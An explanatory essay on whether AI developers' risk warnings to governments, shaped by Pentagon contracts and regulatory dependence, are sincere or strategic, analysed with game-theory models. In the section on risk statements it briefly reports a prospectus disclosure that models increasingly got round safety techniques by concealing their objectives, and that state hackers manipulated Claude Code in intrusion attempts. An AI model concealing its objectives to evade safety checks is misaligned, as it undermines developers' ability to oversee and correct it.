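# Strategic and sincere risk warnings from AI developers that depend on government contracts

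## What is a strategic warning, and how far do AI developers depend on governments?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their executives often warn officials that AI could help criminals break into computer networks, give China a military advantage, or escape human control. The companies also sell AI to these officials. All four signed agreements in 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. Anthropic has spent most of 2026 in a public fight with the department over how the military may use its models.

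Governments therefore learn about the dangers of AI largely from people who want their business and have reason to fear their displeasure. This raises the suspicion of threat inflation, presenting a danger as greater or more urgent than the speaker's own evidence supports. It also raises the opposite suspicion of risk suppression, withholding or softening bad news that the speaker's own evidence supports. A company could be guilty of neither, or of both if they concern different dangers.

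### Belief and truth

A sincere warning states the risk as the speaker believes it to be. A strategic warning departs from what the speaker believes, because the speaker has chosen its content or strength for its effect on the listener. Everyone who gives a warning wants it to have some effect, and choosing a good moment or a vivid phrase does not make it strategic if it still conveys how large the speaker believes the risk is.

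Whether a warning is sincere or strategic doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose a developer's biologists conclude in good faith that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company tells the government. If laboratory trials then show that novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, the warning was sincere but false. Now suppose an executive privately thinks that Chinese firms are two years behind, but tells a Senate committee that they are three months behind to help a subsidy pass. If a Chinese firm matches the best American model three months later, his warning was strategic but happened to be true.

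A person who profits from a warning may also be sincere. The head of a security company may believe that hospital networks are vulnerable to AI-assisted attack, say so at every opportunity, and sell hospitals the remedy. Her financial interest is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show whether she believes it.

Hard cases mostly concern the stated size of a risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If he privately thought the probability was 2%, his public estimate would be threat inflation; if he thought it was 50%, the same estimate would be risk suppression. Listeners cannot tell from the estimate whether he believes it, and the outcome will not tell them either, since humanity's survival would be compatible with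 a private estimate of 2%, 10–25% or 50%.

A company also has no single belief to check its warning against, because its researchers disagree and its lawyers edit what they write. The workable standard is the company's own evidence, meaning its test results, its internal correspondence and the precautions it pays for. Whether either suspicion above is correct depends on that evidence, which outsiders rarely see.

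### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs its adoption of AI, announced the four awards on 14 July 2025. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, and the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025). The announcement had few details. Most of what outsiders know comes from more than 400 pages of contract paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

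The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to what the Pentagon calls warfighting, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could give them datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would give the Pentagon access to their best models, briefings on their performance, and projections of where the technology is heading. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four firms would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

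The companies also agreed to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI" and to comment on the Pentagon's adoption plans, so they help shape the strategy that will guide its purchases. A follow-up article, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agreement lasts two years and describes a disputed draft about how rarely its models should refuse military requests.

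The provision most relevant here required the companies to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", where threat ideation roughly means organised brainstorming about what might go wrong. In the contracts, the Pentagon reasoned that frontier developers have experience of forecasting risk and can anticipate the next wave of models, so they could help the military to "avoid strategic surprise" and limit the dangers of those models. These four companies have therefore contracted to warn the government about AI.

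Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She argued that they end up deciding questions on which lives depend, which she called a "subversion of democratic processes", and she wanted independent assessment instead. She also said that the developers' forecasts so far offered little evidence and emphasised risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence.

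The terms create a clear conflict of interest because the Pentagon has hired companies to describe the hazards of their own products. Her charge that the forecasts are skewed is harder to assess. The reporters obtained contracts but not the forecasts delivered under them, and a firm might say different things in a classified briefing than in public. The Pentagon's reason also has some merit. Developers work with a model before anyone else does, so a buyer who didn't ask them about it would miss useful information.

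Much therefore depends on whether the buyer can check the answers. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) doubt that it can. They found that the Pentagon had sharply cut back its own testing of major weapons systems, and they question whether officials even have the data to monitor products whose workings the vendors treat as proprietary. They add that industry leaders increasingly help shape the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, made a narrower complaint to DefenseScoop. When officials were asked how they would test the four companies' models, they answered with a phrase about "risk management practices". He thought they could simply have said that they would work with the companies to understand how each one tests its own models, though that approach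 would also have started from the vendors' testing.

### Three classes of risk statement

The Pentagon contracts require forecasts about the companies' own upcoming models, whereas Khlaaf says developers like to talk about an arms race and extinction. Claims about an arms race concern other countries, and claims about extinction concern a technology that nobody has yet built. A developer's interests may differ across these subjects, so it helps to sort risk statements by subject.

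Some warnings concern threats from rival states. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military, has said that the West has "lost deterrence" against China through too much regulation and bureaucracy. Toh and Ayoub quote him as an example of the pressure on the Pentagon to move faster. Palantir is not a frontier developer, but frontier developers make similar statements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for a stock-market listing, warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and said the company was committed to working with free societies to prevent it.

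Other warnings concern the dangers of future AI in general. In the best-known passage of the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is also a warning of this kind. Such warnings don't refer to a specific product or date, and if they are true, they apply to every developer's models.

The remaining class covers defects in the speaker's own product. Anthropic disclosed several in its prospectus. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan reports the company's warning that misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) could corrupt that work or carry over into the training of later models. The company also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques,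 partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure the problem might decline as a result. Lawyers put risks into a prospectus partly to protect the company from later shareholder suits, so such disclosures are not necessarily candid, but these ones do admit problems with products the company sells.

In February 2026, during negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic said that the frontier models of the time were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The statement was about the whole industry's models, which included Anthropic's own. The Pentagon was its customer and wanted no restriction on using them for such weapons.

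Some statements are hard to classify as strategic or sincere. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* recounts from the filing that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers manipulating its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and that they succeeded in a few cases. A company can present the same facts as a warning about China or as an admission that its safeguards failed, and choosing which to emphasize is one way it could be strategic without saying anything false.

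### Dependence measured in revenue

Dependence is how much a developer would lose if a government withdrew its money, access, permission or goodwill. Money is the easiest of these to measure and, for Anthropic, the least significant. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that in February 2026 the company put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. The full $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement is about 1.4% of that, or 0.7% a year if the agreement ran for two years, as OpenAI's did. By May annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, which reduced the yearly share to about 0.2%.

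Even these percentages overstate the contract's value, because a ceiling is only the most that the Pentagon may spend. The journalist Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's supposed $200 million agreement. A separate contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was worth more, at $3.5 million, and had attracted almost no attention. For the 2025 awards, the Pentagon used a type of agreement that does not have to be disclosed on the government's public spending website. Harris and Cho found only one Anthropic contract on that site, worth $18,960, with the State Department.

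Established defence contractors depend on governments much more than AI developers do. The figures below for the contractors come from a post on Dubach's personal blog, *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The figure for Anthropic comes from its prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

| Company | Government share of revenue | Source |
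|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% | Dubach |
| Palantir | 53.7% (2025) | Dubach |
| Anthropic | under 1% | Mint |

Dubach estimates 2% for Anthropic, but the company's figure contradicts this. On either figure, Anthropic depends far less on the government than Lockheed, which would have very little business left if the government stopped buying from it. Losing every government contract would barely affect Anthropic's quarterly results.

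The share may grow. On 27 October 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the civilian government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that federal, state, local and tribal bodies get a 40% discount with no minimum spend, and that about 500 government organisations already use Anthropic's Claude models, by the company's count. Anthropic estimates the deal could save the government $1 billion. If all of that came from the discount, agencies would pay about $1.5 billion, several times the Pentagon ceiling, over however many years the estimate covers.

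Future government contracts may be larger, and a company can defer to a customer it only hopes to have. Dubach points to the Pentagon's request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in 2026. Toh and Ayoub note that this figure includes the drones themselves and leaves out much of the military's other spending on AI. Any estimate of how much of it might reach developers of language models is a guess.

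### Access, permission and punishment

A developer can depend on a government that pays it almost nothing, partly because the government controls access to classified work. No private customer can provide the briefings and test data in the 2025 agreements, and a developer that loses them knows less about what the military wants than its competitors do. Gaining access is slow. Dubach gives 243 days as the average time to process a security clearance, and a company that does classified work needs separate staff and facilities for it. Once a model is embedded in classified systems, replacing it is expensive for the buyer too, which protects existing suppliers from competitors.

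The Pentagon added to its AI suppliers on 1 May 2026, when the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose products the department would deploy on classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that some early reports counted seven because officials added Oracle a few hours later. The list did not include Anthropic, which says that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, in 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the Pentagon had told neither Congress nor the public what the contracts contained beyond the phrase about lawful use. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet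 released a model.

Having so many suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since falling out with the company, and had promised never to rely on a single provider again.

Permission to sell matters far more to Anthropic's finances than the Pentagon contract does. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and the department lifted the order on 30 June. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), or about $127 million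 a day. The Pentagon contract's ceiling is less than two days' revenue at that rate. If the order cost Anthropic even a tenth of its sales over those 18 days, it lost about $230 million, more than the contract's maximum value.

Governments attach smaller conditions as well. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes contract terms on "unbiased AI" that the Pentagon issued in October 2026. Under one of them, a vendor has 15 business days to respond after officials notify it in writing that a model's output may breach the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer that wants military business now has to be careful about its models' output as well as its executives' statements.

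The last kind of dependence is exposure to government punishment that can affect a company's sales to private customers. The leading case is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which the company is still fighting in court. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Mint compared this with SpaceX's filing, which warned that the company could lose government business if its relations with federal agencies worsened. Anthropic's warning also covered customers and partners in general. The government's share of a company's revenue does not capture this risk, because the money at risk is recorded as private sales.

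The damage from such punishment is uncertain. Harris and Cho report that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after the Pentagon acted, while others waited to see what would happen. They suggest that the financial effect may not be significant, reporting that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the president told agencies to stop using it, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May. Anthropic has said that the government is harming it "irreparably", but its lawsuits give it a reason to overstate the harm. On the other hand, its sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. What a company will dare to tell a government depends more on the loss it expects than on the loss it later suffers, and in February 2026 nobody at Anthropic could have known that the public would respond by downloading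 the app.

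## When does a warning from an interested party tell the listener anything?

An official who hears a warning from a developer usually cannot read the company's internal correspondence. She can still judge how much more often developers give such a warning when the danger is real than when it isn't. She can then use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update her estimate of the risk.

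### What a warning does to the odds

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that some risk is high, and developers know whether it is. Half the developers are sincere and warn only when the risk is high. The other half are strategic and always warn. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is high in 300, and the developer warns in all of them. In the other 700, the 350 strategic developers warn and the sincere ones don't. The listener hears 650 warnings, of which 300 are true, so a warning raises the chance of high risk from 30% to 46%. Strategic developers gave 500 of the 650 warnings, so a warning also raises the chance that the developer is strategic from 50% to 77%.

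She should therefore worry more than before, even though the speaker would probably have said the same thing anyway. If a leaked memo later proved that this developer issues warnings regardless of what it knows, she should go back to 30% but no lower, because learning that a speaker is strategic is not evidence that the danger is absent. How far a warning should move her depends on the share of developers that are strategic. If only one in ten were, a warning would raise her estimate to 81%, and if nine in ten were, to 32%.

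Now suppose that strategic developers never warn, perhaps because they fear losing sales. The only warnings then come from sincere developers facing a high risk, so a warning proves that the risk is high. Silence is less informative. Developers stay silent in 850 cases out of 1,000, and the risk is high in 150 of those, so silence lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of high risk only to 18%. If strategic developers always warned, silence would lower it to zero.

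These figures assume that sincere developers are never mistaken. If they instead judge the risk correctly four times in five, a warning raises the chance of high risk to only 39% when the strategic half always warn. When the strategic half never warn, a warning still proves that the developer is sincere, but it raises the chance of high risk to 63% rather than 100%, because a sincere developer can be wrong.

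The strategic developers in this example follow a fixed rule. Real developers would decide what to say based on how they expect the official to react, and her reaction would depend on how she thinks they decide. Economists have used game theory to study this problem since the 1970s.

### Cheap talk

A message is cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed speaker who sends such a message to a listener, whose action then affects them both. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) sets out a simple version. The risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses how strongly to respond on the same scale, and her loss is the square of the gap between her response and the true risk. The speaker knows the risk but wants a response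 that is higher than the risk by his bias, b. If b is 0.05 and the risk is 0.40, he wants a response of 0.45.

The listener can't rely on exact reports in this setting. If she took them at face value, the speaker would report 0.45 when he saw 0.40. If she learned to subtract 0.05, he would add 0.10. However much she subtracts, he gains by adding a little more. He can still communicate through vague reports, because they leave him only a few widely spaced responses to choose from, so he can't ask for one that is only slightly higher.

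With b at 0.05, at most three distinct reports survive, which we can call low, medium and high. "Low" means that the risk is below 0.13, "medium" that it lies between 0.13 and 0.47, and "high" that it is above 0.47. The listener responds to each at the midpoint of its range, so at about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A speaker who sees a risk of exactly 0.13 would like a response of 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30, so he doesn't mind which of the two he gets. Just below the cut he prefers to say "low", and just above it "medium". Krishna and Morgan give the general formula for the cuts. With N reports, the nth cut falls at

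aₙ = n/N − 2n(N − n)b

and N can be no larger than keeps the first cut above zero. Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, so reports of high risk are the vaguest. The table applies the formula to several biases, with a negative b for a speaker who wants a weaker response than the listener would choose.

| Speaker's bias (b) | Most reports that can survive | Cuts between them |
|---|---|---|
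| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 |
| −0.05 | 3 | 0.53 and 0.87 |
| −0.10 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 or more, either way | 1 | none |

Once the bias b reaches 0.25, a single report covers the whole scale and gives the listener no information. With b at 0.05, the three vague reports still cut the listener's average loss from 0.083 to 0.016, about four-fifths of the reduction that perfect honesty would achieve.

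A downward bias reverses the pattern. When b is −0.05, "high" means above 0.87 and "low" means anything up to 0.53. A developer known to want a light response can therefore give a precise alarm but only a vague reassurance. The opposite is true of a developer known to want a strong response.

The vagueness of Anthropic's warning to investors about existential risk doesn't show an upward bias. The speaker in the model knows the risk exactly and chooses to be vague. In reality, nobody knows how dangerous future AI will be, so even an honest speaker has to be vague.

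The model also assumes that each side has worked out what the other will do. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, doubts that people manage this in unfamiliar situations. They can learn it from similar cases, but they often have no clear precedents, and experiments suggest that few people work it out by reasoning alone. He prefers models in which people think only a step or two ahead, starting from the assumption that others mean what they say. In these models, cheap talk can sway a listener even when her interests are directly opposed to the speaker's, which should be impossible if both understood the game. Officials have few precedents for a warning about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so some may believe developers too readily and others may dismiss them for having a product to sell. Even among sophisticated players, there is always an outcome in which the listener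 ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to make his messages informative, so the three reports are the best case.

### Evidence that can be checked

Developers have evidence as well as opinions, and some of that evidence can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

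In a simple example, a developer tests a model, obtains a danger score between 0 and 100, and can either publish the score or keep quiet. It wants a government official to think the danger is low. If every developer kept quiet, she would assume an average score of 50, so any developer with a score below 50 would do better to publish. She would then infer that the silent ones average 75, and those between 50 and 75 would publish as well. The process continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, officials would not need the power to compel disclosure, because they could assume that any silent developer had the worst score.

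Unravelling stops early if the official isn't sure that the developer has a score. Dye made this point in 1985 about companies' disclosures to investors. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. Developers with scores below about 59 publish, while those with higher scores stay silent, and the official can't tell them from developers with nothing to publish. The official treats silence as a score of 59, so a model that scored 95 looks much safer than it is. Even if four developers in five had run the test, scores above 69 would stay hidden.

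This is a serious problem for AI because developers choose which tests to run. A company that expects a bad result can skip the test and so have no result to hide. A company may also have a legitimate reason to stay silent. A detailed demonstration of a model breaking into a power grid would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack, and classified results cannot be published. The official cannot easily tell whether a company is silent for reasons like these or because it is concealing a bad result.

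The listener also has to know which way the developer wants to push her. She should suspect that a missing result is alarming if the developer wants the danger to look small, but the result may be reassuring if the developer wants a larger defence budget.

The assumption that speakers cannot lie is also doubtful. A published score may be accurate even though the company picked an easy test, and as Toh and Ayoub argued, the Pentagon may lack the data to notice. Most statements by developers fall between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines this middle ground, where people can lie but face some penalty for it. For example, a false claim in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, so it is riskier than a false claim in an interview. A warning deserves more weight where the penalty for a false claim is larger, though lawyers who fear suits over omitted risks have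 little reason to cut an exaggerated one from a prospectus.

### Acts that cost something

A speaker who cannot prove a claim can try to support it by doing something expensive. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) traces the formal study of such acts to Spence's 1973 work on education. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree but cannot see ability directly. Suppose being taken for an able worker brings $60,000 in extra pay. If a degree costs an able worker $40,000 in fees and effort, but costs a less able one $80,000 because he struggles with the work, only the able will get it. Employers can then use the degree to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches nothing useful.

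With two kinds of speaker, the gain from being believed must be more than one kind loses by sending the signal and less than the other loses. With many kinds, Sobel uses the single-crossing condition. For example, if a less able worker is indifferent between a little education at a low wage and more education at a higher wage, a more able worker must strictly prefer the second.

A developer could try to show that its warning is sincere by delaying the model it calls dangerous. Suppose the delay costs $1 billion in sales and being believed is worth $500 million to the developer. A sincere developer expects an early release to lead to accidents costing it $800 million, so it expects the delay to cost only $200 million on balance. An insincere developer expects no accidents, so it expects to lose the full $1 billion. Only the sincere developer gains by delaying, so an official can judge a developer's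 sincerity by whether it delays.

If being believed is worth $1.5 billion, perhaps because a frightened government will pay for safer models, sincere and insincere developers both delay, and the official learns nothing. Sobel calls this pooling. A large sacrifice is therefore not enough to show sincerity. The official has to compare it with what an insincere developer would gain by making it, and the developer knows much more about that than she does.

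The listener may also not know how much the developer gave up. A model it delayed may not have been ready for release. The sacrifice may also have pleased customers, investors or job applicants, who all hear what a developer says to a government. The worker in Spence's signaling model had only employers to impress. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms put government business at risk, but the public responded by downloading the company's app, so it is hard to tell how much the company gave up overall.

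What an act signals also depends on what people expect. Sobel shows that the same signalling game usually has many possible outcomes, including some in which everyone sends the same signal. If every developer routinely held back a new model for three months, one more delay would show nothing, though a developer that skipped it might look reckless. In a separating outcome, where sincere and strategic developers send different signals, the sincere ones pay for a signal they wouldn't need if the listener could see what they believed. A small developer may therefore be sincere but unable to afford the signal.

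### Advice against the adviser's leaning

Even cheap talk can be persuasive when it goes against what the speaker is known to want. Calvert (1985) argued in *The value of biased information* that a rational decision maker may sometimes do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one.

Suppose an official plans to deploy a model and will stop only if she thinks the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 60%. Her initial estimate is 30%. A neutral adviser with imperfect evidence warns her in 75% of dangerous cases and 25% of safe ones. His warning raises her estimate to 56%, which isn't enough to stop her, so she gains nothing by asking him. Another adviser favors deployment and warns only when the evidence is overwhelming, which happens in 40% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. His warning raises her estimate to 77%, so she stops.

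The keen adviser is more useful to the official because he is harder to alarm. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and thought such advice especially valuable to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. But the keen adviser's approval is weak evidence of safety. He stays silent in 60% of dangerous cases, so his silence lowers the official's estimate of the probability of danger only from 30% to 21%. Calvert also found that it can sometimes be rational to seek out advice that favours one's existing preference. An official who relied on such advice would learn of a danger only when it was obvious.

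A statement against interest is a claim that harms the speaker if it is believed. If the keen adviser earns a commission on deployment, his warning is an example. On a narrow view of the company's interests, so is Anthropic's statement that frontier models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the official should give it more weight than a warning about China that came with a request for funds. But this inference is only as reliable as her knowledge of those interests, and a company that sells mostly to civilians may gain from being seen to restrain the military.

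### A second adviser

An official who distrusts one developer might consult another. Krishna and Morgan (2001) asked when this helps, using a model in which two advisers both know the exact risk and speak one after the other. The details here come from the paper's 1999 draft, not the published version.

If both advisers want a stronger response than the listener does, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. In the draft's example, one adviser has a bias of 1/40 and the other 1/9. The listener's average loss is 0.0083 if she consults only the first and 0.0332 if she consults only the second. If she consults both, and they know about each other and both messages affect her decision, her loss is at least 0.0247, about three times her loss with the first alone. The first adviser becomes less precise because he has to allow for what the second will say. Four developers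 who all want a larger military AI budget might agree that China is catching up, but in this model their agreement would add nothing to what the listener could learn from the least biased one alone.

Advisers with opposite biases can deter each other from misstating a risk. Suppose the first wants a weaker response than the listener does, and the second wants one 0.05 stronger. The listener announces that she will follow the first adviser's figure unless the second names one at least 0.10 higher, in which case she will follow the second. The true risk is 0.50. If the first adviser says so, the second would like 0.55, but the lowest higher figure she would accept from him is 0.60. That is no closer to 0.55 than 0.50 is, so he agrees with the first. If the first says 0.45, the second can name 0.55 and get exactly what he wants. Understating the risk would therefore get the first adviser a stronger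 response than the truth would, so he reports 0.50.

Under this rule, the listener learns the exact risk whenever it is below 0.90. Above 0.90, the threat fails because it would require a response greater than 1. The first adviser's downward bias can be any size, but the second adviser must not be an extremist, which in this model means having a bias of at least 0.5. Two opposed extremists reveal nothing, and an extremist paired with a moderate is useful only if the moderate speaks second.

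An official could consult both a developer that wants light regulation and a critic that wants strict regulation. But the critic rarely sees the developer's test results, and a critic that doesn't know the true figure is 0.50 cannot object when the developer says 0.45. Consulting opposed advisers works in the model because both have the evidence, which is an argument for giving critics access to the test results.

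Imperfect knowledge also changes the result for advisers who are biased in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan assumed identical information to isolate the strategic effect, and they acknowledge that real experts know different things. Four developers that have tested four different models may together know more than any one of them, even if all four want the same budget. The official must determine whether their agreement comes from separate evidence or from shared interests.

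Later findings vary with the assumptions. Lu (2017) found that full disclosure by advisers does not hold up when they might observe the risk with some error, but that it is still best to consult advisers with small, opposite biases. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a listener who can commit herself in advance may instead prefer two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* adds that when disclosing checkable evidence is costly, each speaker may disclose less because others are disclosing, so having more speakers can leave the listener worse off.

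A government can also hire its own advisers, who share its aims but know less than the developers. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) examines a leader choosing between these two kinds of adviser. If she starts by consulting both and the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, she may have to drop the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. If the informed adviser's bias grows further, she replaces him. A public institute that tests AI models would be the loyal adviser here, and these results suggest that adding its advice to a developer's does not always help. But the institute could reduce the developer's information advantage by running its own tests.

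### When the listener does not know the bias

In most of these models, the listener knows what the speaker wants, but an official dealing with an AI developer often doesn't even know which way the developer is biased.

Suppose a developer tells her that its new model can find weaknesses in hospital networks. The warning may be against the developer's interest, because she could restrict sales, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. It may equally be an advertisement, because a military cyber unit might want to buy a model that can break into a hospital. It could also support safety rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. She cannot apply Calvert's argument until she knows which of these effects the developer cares about most.

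In the Bayesian example, the same warning raised the chance of high risk to 46% if strategic developers always warn and to 100% if they never do. Suppose that half of all developers are sincere, a quarter always warn and a quarter never do. A warning then raises the chance to 56%, and silence lowers it to about 13%. The listener's view of the companies' motives affects her estimate as much as the warning does. She may also be unsure what a warning means. In the cheap-talk model, "high" meant above 0.47 from a speaker with a bias of 0.05 and above 0.87 from one with a bias of −0.05, so a listener who didn't know the speaker's bias could not tell how alarmed to be.

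The size of the bias is also hard to estimate, and it may differ from one danger to another. It seems small judging by a Pentagon contract worth less than two days of a developer's revenue, but large judging by the government's power to stop the developer's sales.

Uncertainty about motives can also distort honest advice. A sincere developer may play down a danger it believes in, for fear of seeming to be selling something, so that officials will trust it next time. A second opinion doesn't necessarily help. Karakoç (2022) found in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* that when experts might be either moderately or extremely biased, a listener who worries enough about extreme bias may do better with one expert than with two.

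Requiring developers to declare their interests could leave both them and the government worse off. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared advice from experts who had to reveal their bias with advice from experts who didn't, and in many of their cases both sides did better without the rule. An expert known to be heavily biased can convey little because the listener gives the advice little weight, but the same expert can be more precise if the listener thinks the bias might be moderate. The listener in the paper knows what kinds of expert exist and how common each kind is, whereas an official who has dealt with only a handful of frontier developers, each with different customers and different reasons to fear the government, knows much less.

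## Why would a party that depends on a patron exaggerate a threat?

An official who doesn't know a speaker's motives can still work out the speaker's incentives. Political scientists and economists have studied the incentives of several kinds of client, meaning a party that depends on a patron for money or protection. These include governments that receive military aid, agencies that ask legislatures for budgets, and exiles who want a foreign army to overthrow their enemy. Like AI developers, each claims to know more about some danger than the patron that pays for protection from it.

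### Why the two sides can't simply share what they know

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight, since war is costly and both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each at least what it expects to gain by fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and war would cost each of them $20 and give each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

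The two sides can miss this range if each knows something that the other doesn't. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 satisfies both. They could compare what they know about their armies, but each wants a larger share, and a state that looks stronger or more willing to fight will get one. Each therefore has a reason to exaggerate. A state may also have a reason to hide its strength, if revealing it would help the enemy prepare.

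Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance. Japan had good intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But announcing this wouldn't have worked, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. In Fearon's model, a claim that a weak state could make as easily as a strong one generally has no effect on what the other side demands.

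In the same way, a patron and a client can fail to make a deal that would benefit both. Suppose a security firm knows whether the danger to a city's water supply is severe or mild. The city doesn't know, and it can't judge the firm's work either. Protection from a severe danger is worth $100 million to the city and costs the firm $60 million. Protection from a mild one is worth $20 million and costs $10 million. Some price would suit both sides in each case, but the firm would like to call any danger severe. If the city thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is severe, protection is worth $44 million to it on average, so it refuses to pay $60 million. At any lower price the firm would accept the job only if the danger were mild, so the city will pay no more than $20 million and goes unprotected if the danger is severe.

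Misrepresentation doesn't always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that which disputes end in fighting depends on chance. Fearon's account explains why a client might be tempted to misstate a danger, but not how often clients do so.

### When ending the threat ends the payment

Some clients can affect how long a danger lasts as well as how they describe it. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models a government that receives American military aid because terrorists operate on its territory. The United States first decides how much aid to give. The government then attacks the terrorists, defends itself against them, or negotiates. The aid makes the government more likely to win if it fights, but stops once the terrorists are gone.

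The host government knows better than Washington how hard it is trying to destroy the terrorist group, so if the group survives, Washington can't easily tell whether the host was unable or unwilling to destroy it. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side bears the consequences of choices that the other makes out of its sight. A host that receives $100 million a year while the group survives, and could otherwise expect it to last ten years, gives up $900 million by destroying it in the first year. The model therefore predicts that aid will do little to end terrorist groups sooner.

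It also predicts that the United States may keep paying. A settlement with the terrorists would threaten the aid too, so a host that receives aid has less reason to make one. The United States may prefer an unfinished war to a deal that brings the group into government, so it may think the aid is worth the money even if it knows the host is not trying hard to win.

Bapat tested the model on data from 1997 to 2006 and found that American military aid was associated with a 59% increase in how long terrorist groups survived, and an 83% increase in hosts whose foreign policy was close to Washington's. Economists who later repeated the analysis with yearly data found the same pattern for British, French and German aid. In one comparison, an average amount of aid lengthened a group's survival by 30% to 128%, depending on the donor. Aid from other countries partly offset the effect, perhaps because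 those donors cared less about the terrorists.

These estimates could be misleading, because donors may give most to countries whose terrorists are hardest to defeat. The later researchers tried to correct for this with changes in the donor's total public spending, which affects how much aid it can give but should not affect a distant terrorist group. But anything else that changed over the same years could distort the result. The data also record only how long groups lasted, so they don't show what governments told Washington about them.

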